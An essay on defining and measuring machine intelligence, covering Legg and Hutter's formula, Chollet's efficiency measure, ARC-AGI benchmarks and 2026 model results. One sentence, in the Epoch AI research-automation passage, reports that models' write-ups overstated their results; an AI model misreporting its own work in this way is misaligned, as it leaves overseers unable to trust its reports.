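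The letter is right that knowing a machine's origin should affect how we interpret its behavior. An LLM was trained on countless descriptions of sadness, so "I feel sad" is much weaker evidence of sadness from an LLM than from a child. But no working machine could pass the test Vannacci proposes, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does. People might fail it too. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. A mechanistic explanation and one in terms of intelligence can both be true. For example, electrical signals fully account for a chess program's move, but it is also true that the program moved its knight to attack the queen.

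Engineers can also know how they trained a network without knowing how it works. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 113, but they still had to examine its weights to discover that it was adding by rotation. Similarly, natural selection explains why people have brains, but not how a mathematician finds a proof.

### Who has to prove what

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argues in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* that the burden of proof is on the doubters. He thinks present systems show every sign of intelligence, so he proposes to assume that they are intelligent until someone devises a clear experiment in which people succeed and machines fail. In his view, foolish mistakes don't refute this assumption, because brilliant people make them too. Voltaire insisted that fossil shells were the remains of travelers' picnics, and Newton stuck a needle into his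 own eye socket. Meyer also argues that machines can be intelligent without working the way people do, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

Meyer's challenge is a fair one for anyone who predicts that machines will fail at something. Yiu and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2023, and children beat every language model at finding substitutes for missing tools. A later model came close to adult performance on a similar test. But the challenge doesn't apply to Searle, who assumes from the start that the machine succeeds at everything. Meyer also calls the Chinese Room circular, but this misreads Searle as denying that the man knows Chinese only because he doesn't work like a Chinese speaker. The man knows he can't read Chinese just as anyone knows which languages they can't read. The weak point in Searle's argument is the step from the man not understanding Chinese to the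 whole system not understanding it.

Agüera y Arcas has a reply that doesn't depend on who has the burden of proof. If something walks into a forest and eats only the fruit, it must have learned to recognize fruit. Nobody talks about "fruit zombies" that pick out the fruit without recognizing it, because recognizing fruit means being able to pick it out.

Performing the function seems to be enough for recognition, provided that the ability holds up under new conditions. The network that detected pneumonia partly by identifying the hospital did worse on images from elsewhere, so it had not fully learned to recognize pneumonia. The same reasoning works for predicting and for choosing effective actions. Agüera y Arcas also applies it to consciousness, where it works less well, because there is no contradiction in a machine reliably picking the ripest fruit without experiencing sweetness.

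### Disputes about facts and disputes about a word

Chalmers has suggested a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. Both sides stop using the word and see whether they still disagree about anything. Only some of these objections would remain if nobody could use the word "intelligent".

| Objection | What the two sides would still disagree about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone can't teach meaning | What a model trained only on text can get right | Tests on unfamiliar situations |
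| LLMs don't represent the world | What goes on inside the model | Reading and altering its internal activity |
| Intelligence needs a body | Which abilities a system can acquire without one | Comparing systems with and without bodies |
| A program can't produce understanding | Whether a machine consciously grasps any meaning | No agreed test |
| Thought is immaterial | Whether human thought is more than a physical process | Philosophical argument, if anything |
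| A known mechanism already explains what LLMs do | Possibly nothing | A decision about how to use the word |

If critics were right about the first two rows, an LLM would detect fewer patterns and predict less well than it seems to, which would weaken the functional case for calling it intelligent. That case could still hold if Searle were right, because a machine that understood nothing would still forecast the weather, though many people would then prefer not to call this intelligence.

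The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that airplanes fly, but not that submarines swim. Russian uses the same verb for a fish swimming and a ship sailing, so Russian speakers can use it for submarines too, while agreeing with English speakers about what submarines do.

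## What separates narrow from general intelligence

Stockfish plays chess better than any human, but it can't play draughts and couldn't learn to, however much it practised. A three-year-old can't play either game but could learn both within a few years. When people call a system narrow or general, they mix up three quantities that can vary separately. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do to a given standard. Depth is how well it does a particular task. Learning ability is how much new skill it gains from a given amount of instruction or practice.

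Stockfish has great depth, almost no breadth and no ability to learn another game. A phone with a hundred apps is fairly broad, since it can play chess, plan a route and translate a menu. But it can't learn a newly invented card game until a programmer writes another app. A child has little depth at anything but learns quickly.

A test can easily make a system's abilities look broader than they are. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out that a computer could contain a special program for each kind of IQ question, such as number sequences, patterns in shapes and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else. Psychologists don't have to worry about this when they test people.

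Breadth is also hard to measure. Chess could count as one task, or openings and endgames could count as separate ones. Anyone who wants a single number for breadth has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and found that most had three things in common: an individual acting in some environment, a goal, and situations that the individual couldn't fully anticipate. They summed these up as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a formula:

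Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and each reward after any series of events.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment in a set called E. This set contains all the environments a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward in each is at most 1.
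- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), a Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

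In one of their environments, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can do better. In another, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the available reward halves every round. An agent that misses the first five rewards has lost about 97 percent of the total, so the score depends on how fast an agent learns as well as on what it finally achieves.

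The environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its fifth number is 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they treat the use of Occam's razor as a sign of intelligence.

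Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because it does superbly in one environment and badly in almost all others. It would score lower than a crude learning program that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action, picks the best action 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, which considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is theoretical, and no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would score, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory information.

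Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. They approximated the measure by testing agents on a large sample of short, randomly generated programs.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits. A specialist gets full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others. A generalist gets 0.6 in each.

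| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 bits) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B (3 bits) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C (4 bits) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.25 | 0.2625 |

The generalist wins narrowly. If another reference machine can describe environment A in one bit instead of two, perhaps because it has a built-in command for something that happens there, A's weight rises to 0.5. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 0.4125, so the specialist wins, although neither agent has changed. The ranking depends on the choice of reference machine, which the formula does not specify.

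A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change a complexity. If one machine can simulate another using a program of c bits, then any complexity measured on the first is at most c bits higher than on the second. But a one-bit difference reversed the ranking here, and c can be much larger than one. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the order of agents, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

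*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. For example, an environment might behave normally as long as the agent does nothing, but cut off all reward forever as soon as it acts. On a machine that can describe this environment very briefly, doing nothing is almost the best possible strategy. AIXI can also score close to the minimum if its designer and its examiner use different machines. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

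Prediction depends much less than action on the choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when an ideal predictor forecasts a sequence generated by some program, changing the machine adds only a fixed number of mistakes. A forecaster sees the outcome of every forecast, so the evidence eventually outweighs a bad starting assumption. But an agent that starts out convinced that a door leads to disaster may never open it, and so never find out that it was wrong. Within the functional definition, acting is therefore harder to score objectively than predicting.

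Markus Müller tried to solve this problem in 2010 by finding a natural reference machine. He compared how short a program each machine needs to simulate the others, but proved that this method does not single out any machine. Accepting only machines that a standard computer can simulate with a short program still requires someone to choose the standard computer, as Leike and Hutter point out.

Even with an agreed machine, simple environments may count for too much. An environment of 10 bits has about 10²⁷ times the weight of one of 100 bits. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's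 razor. That rejection seems right, because the addition example gave a good reason to prefer short rules but no reason to think that success in simple environments matters more. The human body has no short description, so a system that only diagnosed cancer would score almost nothing, however many lives it saved.

Deep Blue's low total is therefore a poor measure of how well it plays chess. Its V for chess is high on any machine, but its total is low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complicated one.

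### Chollet's efficiency at learning

François Chollet's 2019 definition measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, the organization that runs his benchmarks, still uses it, and calls a system generally intelligent if it can learn as efficiently as people do. Chollet counts two things that a system may bring to a new task. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, whether evolution or a programmer supplied it. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Without its averages over tasks and some further weights, the formula is roughly

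efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training examples don't provide. It is 0 if a system can do the task by repeating what it has seen, and close to 1 if almost everything about the task is new. The formula also measures priors and experience relative to the size of the solution, so a prior of 0.1 means the system started with a tenth of what it needed.

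Suppose two programs learn to play a card game equally well, so a spectator couldn't tell them apart by their play, and the game's generalization difficulty is 0.5. One started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.4, so its efficiency is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The other started with priors of 0.4 and needed experience of 1.6, because it had to see the same things several times before it used them. Its efficiency is 0.5 / (0.4 + 1.6) = 0.25.

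Chollet denies that skill alone is intelligence because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, as ARC Prize points out. A person who plays chess well learned it with the same brain that learns everything else, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn, whereas Deep Blue's skill was mainly evidence of its engineers' ability. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Chollet calls intelligence a process and skill its output. On this view, a lookup table that already holds every answer has no intelligence, because it has nothing left to learn.

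Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject this emphasis on efficiency in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argue that although LLMs need far more examples than children do, a difference in efficiency needn't mean a difference in intelligence. In a passage quoted at Daily Nous, they compare two equally good chess masters, one who took ten years to reach that level and one who took a single year.

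The comparison works for chess, but equal skill at chess doesn't mean equal intelligence. If two students with the same teacher passed the same exam, one after a year and the other after ten, most people would think the faster one was brighter. Legg and Hutter also note that a system with unlimited time might solve a problem just by trying a vast number of possibilities, which doesn't take much intelligence. So slow learning counts against LLMs to some extent, but it doesn't cancel what they can do once they have learned. A doctor who works out a puzzling diagnosis from what she already knows is acting intelligently even if she learns nothing new.

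Legg and Hutter draw the line slightly differently, counting speed of learning as part of intelligence but not efficient use of computing power. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller.

Chollet's definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can list everything an LLM saw in training or a child inherited through evolution. His benchmarks get around this with picture puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* is probably right that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but not the whole of it.

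On a strict reading of Chollet, a finished narrow system such as Stockfish is a product of intelligence but isn't intelligent itself. The functional definition also counts the use of what a system has learned as intelligence, such as Stockfish's choice of moves. Chollet gives a good reason not to infer learning ability from skill, but no reason to reserve the word "intelligent" for learning.

### Strange intelligence

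In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Legg and Hutter's definition is similar but lacks the requirement to use information. For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, but they give up on finding the right weight for each kind of task. If someone listed every kind of task, weighted each one, and calculated that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, somebody else could choose weights that are just as plausible and get a very different number.

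Vision shows why it is hard to measure intelligence on a single scale. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make computers do it. A scale that leaves out vision ignores a large part of what human brains do, but including it means deciding how many word puzzles are worth as much as finding your keys on a messy desk, and there is no obvious answer.

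Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is stranger than either. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make, sometimes within the same field. Following Susan Schneider, they also argue that AI need not pass through a humanlike stage before becoming something greater. A system could go from worse than people to better than people at most things without its pattern of strengths and weaknesses ever resembling ours.

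Someone can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image network mistakes the dog for a cat. Critics took this weakness as proof that the networks had never learned what a cat is. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation, that the changes contain real patterns that also occur in normal photographs but that people can't see. They altered pictures in this way, gave them the labels that the fooled network had chosen, and trained a new network on them. To a person, most of the labels were wrong. But the new network could then recognize many unaltered pictures correctly, so the changes must have contained such patterns.

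This is good evidence that such networks detect patterns, though not the ones we use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which we don't treat as proof that people lack intelligence. They conclude that neither a few bizarre failures nor a high score on one kind of test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence. Enough failures across enough tasks would still show that it is narrow. Even when a network has detected a real pattern, its errors can be dangerous, as when a car misreads a stop sign.

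On this view, there is no sharp break between narrow and general systems. People can't sense electric fields in water or find their way by echolocation, so they are narrow in some respects too. A chess program is intelligent within a much smaller range, and it makes no sense to rank its overall intelligence.

Even without a single correct scale, some comparisons aren't arbitrary. In the worked example, the specialist beats the generalist only if its one environment carries more than 60 percent of the weight. It carried about 57 percent under the original machine and about 73 percent under the other. With a thousand environments, only a very peculiar set of weights would put that much on one of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. We can't say exactly how much narrower they are.

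### Whether human intelligence is general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that humans, the usual model of general intelligence, only seem to be general. According to the paper, evolution fitted us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and we feel general because we don't notice the tasks we can't do. Walking across a room feels easier to us than playing chess, although chess is much easier for a computer.

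Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. They say he is good at chess for a human, but not objectively good. An ordinary programmer can now write a program that beats him, so the task can't be especially hard. Carlsen represents the best that human adaptation can achieve, which is far short of what is possible.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so a person can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Kenny Easwaran makes a similar point about computers in a comment at Daily Nous. A universal machine can run any other machine's program, but usually much more slowly,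 so it might be much less intelligent.

The fraction of all possible tasks that a system can do is a poor measure of its generality, although real limits do matter. For example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) ways to sort 1,024 objects into two groups, and nearly all of them follow no rule shorter than a list of which object goes where. Without a pattern to find, no learner could see where some of the objects go and work out where the rest belong, so failing at such tasks doesn't show that a system is specialized.

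Goldfeder and colleagues also use the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that Legg and Hutter's goal isn't feasible. The theorem implies that no learning method is best for every problem. This argument has the same weakness, because the theorem treats all possible problems as equally important, including the patternless ones. But Legg and Hutter weight problems unequally, and their formula measures how well an agent does without requiring it to do well on every problem.

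People can learn medicine, plumbing and chess, so human intelligence is broader than any chess program's abilities, but it isn't unlimited. If human intelligence is partly specialized and still counts as intelligence, then being specialized can't disqualify a machine. This is a strong argument against the claim that Stockfish isn't intelligent because there are things it can't do. It is a weaker argument against requiring a minimum amount of breadth, since people would easily meet that requirement and Stockfish might not.

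Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and to do useful things people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Stockfish does very badly by that standard, but they propose it as a research goal, not a minimum requirement for intelligence. Their proposal also requires someone to decide which tasks are important, which raises the problem of choosing weights again.

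### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence in AI systems and measure generality directly. They found that models which do better on tests of supposed intelligence are not reliably the ones people prefer or the ones that do better at practical tasks. They think such tests rest on three assumptions, which they call generality (a system should do many things well), stability (a fixed set of tasks can represent ability) and realism (intelligence is a real property that explains success). They want to keep only generality, which they define as

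E(M) = the average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q.

Here f(M, t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. If the three environments in the worked example are equally likely, the specialist scores 0.33 and the generalist 0.6.

They defend their choice with a story about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it plays all three. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and that engineer's robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all the sports and, in the story, doesn't find one that works. The comparison is unfair because only the first engineer, who stands for generality, is certain to have trained a robot for polo. The story shows only that practicing a sport helps a robot play it. Experiments are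 needed to find out whether some common ability helps with many tasks.

The formula also has the same structure as Legg and Hutter's, with Q in place of the weights based on complexity. This is more practical, since a hospital can choose Q to match the work it needs done. But a law firm will choose a different Q and may rank the same models in a different order.

An average can't separate breadth from depth either, because a system that scores 0.33 on every task has the same average as the specialist. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a second measure. They arrange tasks by difficulty, plot how often a model succeeds at each level, and calculate the spread S of its successes around their average difficulty. They define generality as 1/S, so a system that succeeds at easier tasks and predictably fails at harder ones counts as more general than one with scattered successes.

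This measure works reasonably well for comparing systems with the same average score, but not systems with different averages. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has an S² of 2³/12, which gives a generality of about 1.22. A model that does the same up to difficulty 10 has an S² of 10³/12 and a generality of only about 0.11. The second model is rated less general even though it solves every task the first one does and many harder ones.

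Dhar and colleagues' proposal implies that a buyer choosing between models doesn't need to ask whether a narrow system is intelligent, which is good advice for many buyers. It doesn't imply that narrow systems lack intelligence. Someone who wants to know what a system is doing needs more than a measure of performance, because a lookup table of good answers would also get a perfect average.

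## How close present systems are to human-level generality

A system has human-level generality if it is competent across roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can do or learn. Nobody can test the whole range, so researchers test parts of it, and the results depend heavily on which parts they choose. By July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The same model scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that people with no training can usually work out within minutes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the low score puzzled its researchers.

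### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure the efficient learning that he equates with intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve more steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about five minutes for one from the second.

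ARC Prize often describes its tests as fully solvable by humans. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task and at least two of them solved it. This shows that some people can solve each task without training, but not that any one person could solve them all.

AI systems took years to make progress on ARC-AGI-1 but improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-2. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1 by trying vast numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 percent in 2025 and 91.25 percent in 2026. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Commercial models score higher, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

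These scores may exaggerate how well the models handle new problems. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, check the solutions automatically, and train on millions of them, until almost every puzzle in the real test is familiar. The foundation suspects this has happened, perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which color. The model's reasoning still used ARC's color code correctly.

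A system also doesn't have to be general to score high on these puzzles. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only about seven million weights, which solved about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. It can only solve puzzles of the kind it trained on, and can't hold a conversation.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the question of memory

In March 2026, the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols. They keep the games for official scoring private and deliberately made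 them different from the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the typical person who completed a level took h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above full marks. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15. An AI that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10 percent.

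At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, the highest of any leading model. The foundation contrasted such scores with humans' ability to solve all the games, but that means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. By that estimate, the gap between the models and the average tester was huge, but only about half the gap between 0.5 and 100 percent.

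OpenAI also traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score to the test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes, and once that list grew too long, the software deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but Chollet partly accepted its objection to the test software. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings available to every customer.

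ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from each of two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same simple software, which keeps only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using the developer's general-purpose features.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
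| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because people don't forget their plans after every move. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, and it shows that models are still poor at selecting which information to keep for later. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should work with either.

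ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. Once a model had grasped the rules, it usually needed about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

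This is some of the best evidence that an LLM can perform all three functions of intelligence together in an unfamiliar setting, because the LLM has to work out the rules of a game, predict what its moves will do, and choose moves that win.

The comparison with people is still incomplete. The test counts actions but not thinking, so a model can reason at great length before each move. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real problems lack. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the "AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) based on the 99.9 percent score. ARC Prize called the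 result meaningful progress but did not claim that the model is AGI.

Results from software written specially for the games are much weaker evidence of generality than results from the adapter. With one such program, from a Duke University team, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The program evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more flexible system, based on an open Chinese model, that tests guesses about a game's rules and saves the confirmed ones in files. The system scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. Frieder attributes this score to many separate design and training choices, so the engineers deserve much of the credit.

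These results also don't apply to every LLM. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in November. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5 and 0.42 percent in October. Evidently, a model that does well on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles can still do poorly on ARC-AGI-3's games.

### Scoring ten human abilities

A test of unfamiliar games leaves out most of what people can do. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a broader measure in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They chose ten abilities to test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate. They weighted the abilities equally and scored two OpenAI models.

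| Ability | What it involves | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing about science, history and everyday life | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems that knowledge alone can't solve | 0 | 7 |
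| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
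| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person with these scores could pass a calculus exam but would forget every new colleague overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide such a gap, since even a system scoring 90 percent would be badly impaired if the missing 10 percent were long-term memory. The total also depends on their choice to weight all abilities equally, and doubling the weight of memory would lower GPT-5's total.

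"A Definition of AGI" describes how developers use a strong ability to compensate for a missing one, which it calls a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a long record of what has happened so far. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter works similarly. It lets the model keep its findings throughout a game, but playing a hundred games doesn't change its weights, so the model doesn't become a more experienced player as a person would.

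Newer models from late 2026 would certainly do better than GPT-5 on some of these tests. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest a large improvement in on-the-spot reasoning, but GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points for that ability, so full marks would add only three points to its total. Long-term learning is probably the hardest problem to solve, because present products still rely mainly on notes and summaries.

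It is reasonable to measure human-level generality with a theory based on people, but the theory's ten abilities summarize how human skills vary together, and a machine's skills may vary differently. The list also leaves out physical skills.

### Jagged intelligence

Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review that people easily misjudge LLMs because, in humans, one skill is often a good guide to similar skills. For example, someone who can solve hard equations can almost certainly handle a simple word problem. LLMs are much less predictable in this way, which is why researchers call their intelligence "jagged". GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example, although its memory settings explain part of its failure at games.

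Mitchell thinks benchmarks conceal this unevenness. Some test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Benchmarks also rarely check whether a model can still solve a problem after someone rewords it. And a system can get the right answer for the wrong reason, like the X-ray network that relied partly on which hospital an image came from.

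Exams designed for people are also less informative when given to AI models. A bar exam tests a small part of the law, and examiners assume that a candidate who knows that part can also do other legal work. This is reasonable for people, who can't memorize a large part of the internet, but a model may have done so, which makes its score much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the job. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell recommends testing AI as psychologists test babies and animals, with experiments designed to rule out simpler explanations.

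The ARC Prize Foundation calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description because it thinks LLMs are still bound to the kinds of task they were trained on. Its *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models reason well when they know a lot about the subject and exact feedback is available to train them. This explains why they do so well at programming and mathematics. In April, the foundation wrote that a model's reasoning, unlike a person's, is bound to its knowledge of a field. But five months later, GPT-6 Astra almost perfectly solved games designed to require no such knowledge. Either the claim was too strong, or OpenAI's training had included many similar games, which outsiders can't rule out.

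The research group Epoch AI tested something closer to invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to devise an AI training method that performed as well as one human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

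Experiments show whether a training method works, so lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation for this failure. But each experiment is slow and expensive, and its result is much less informative than a proof checker's output on a line of mathematics, so a researcher has to judge which few ideas to test. One task and two models are not enough to establish that LLMs can't do this, but they do show that a model can solve a famous mathematical problem and still be far behind people at another kind of research.

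### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The mathematical results are harder to attribute to memorization, because nobody had solved these problems before. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI produced a proof concerning the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force. Faisal mentions both results and reports ARC Prize's view that this work draws on the same abilities as its games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

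Some of these results came from general-purpose models rather than from systems built for mathematics the way Stockfish is built for chess. People also use Claude to write software and draft letters. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the cycle double cover conjecture, also plays video games and works as a programming agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a model the company also sells for office work scored 98 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

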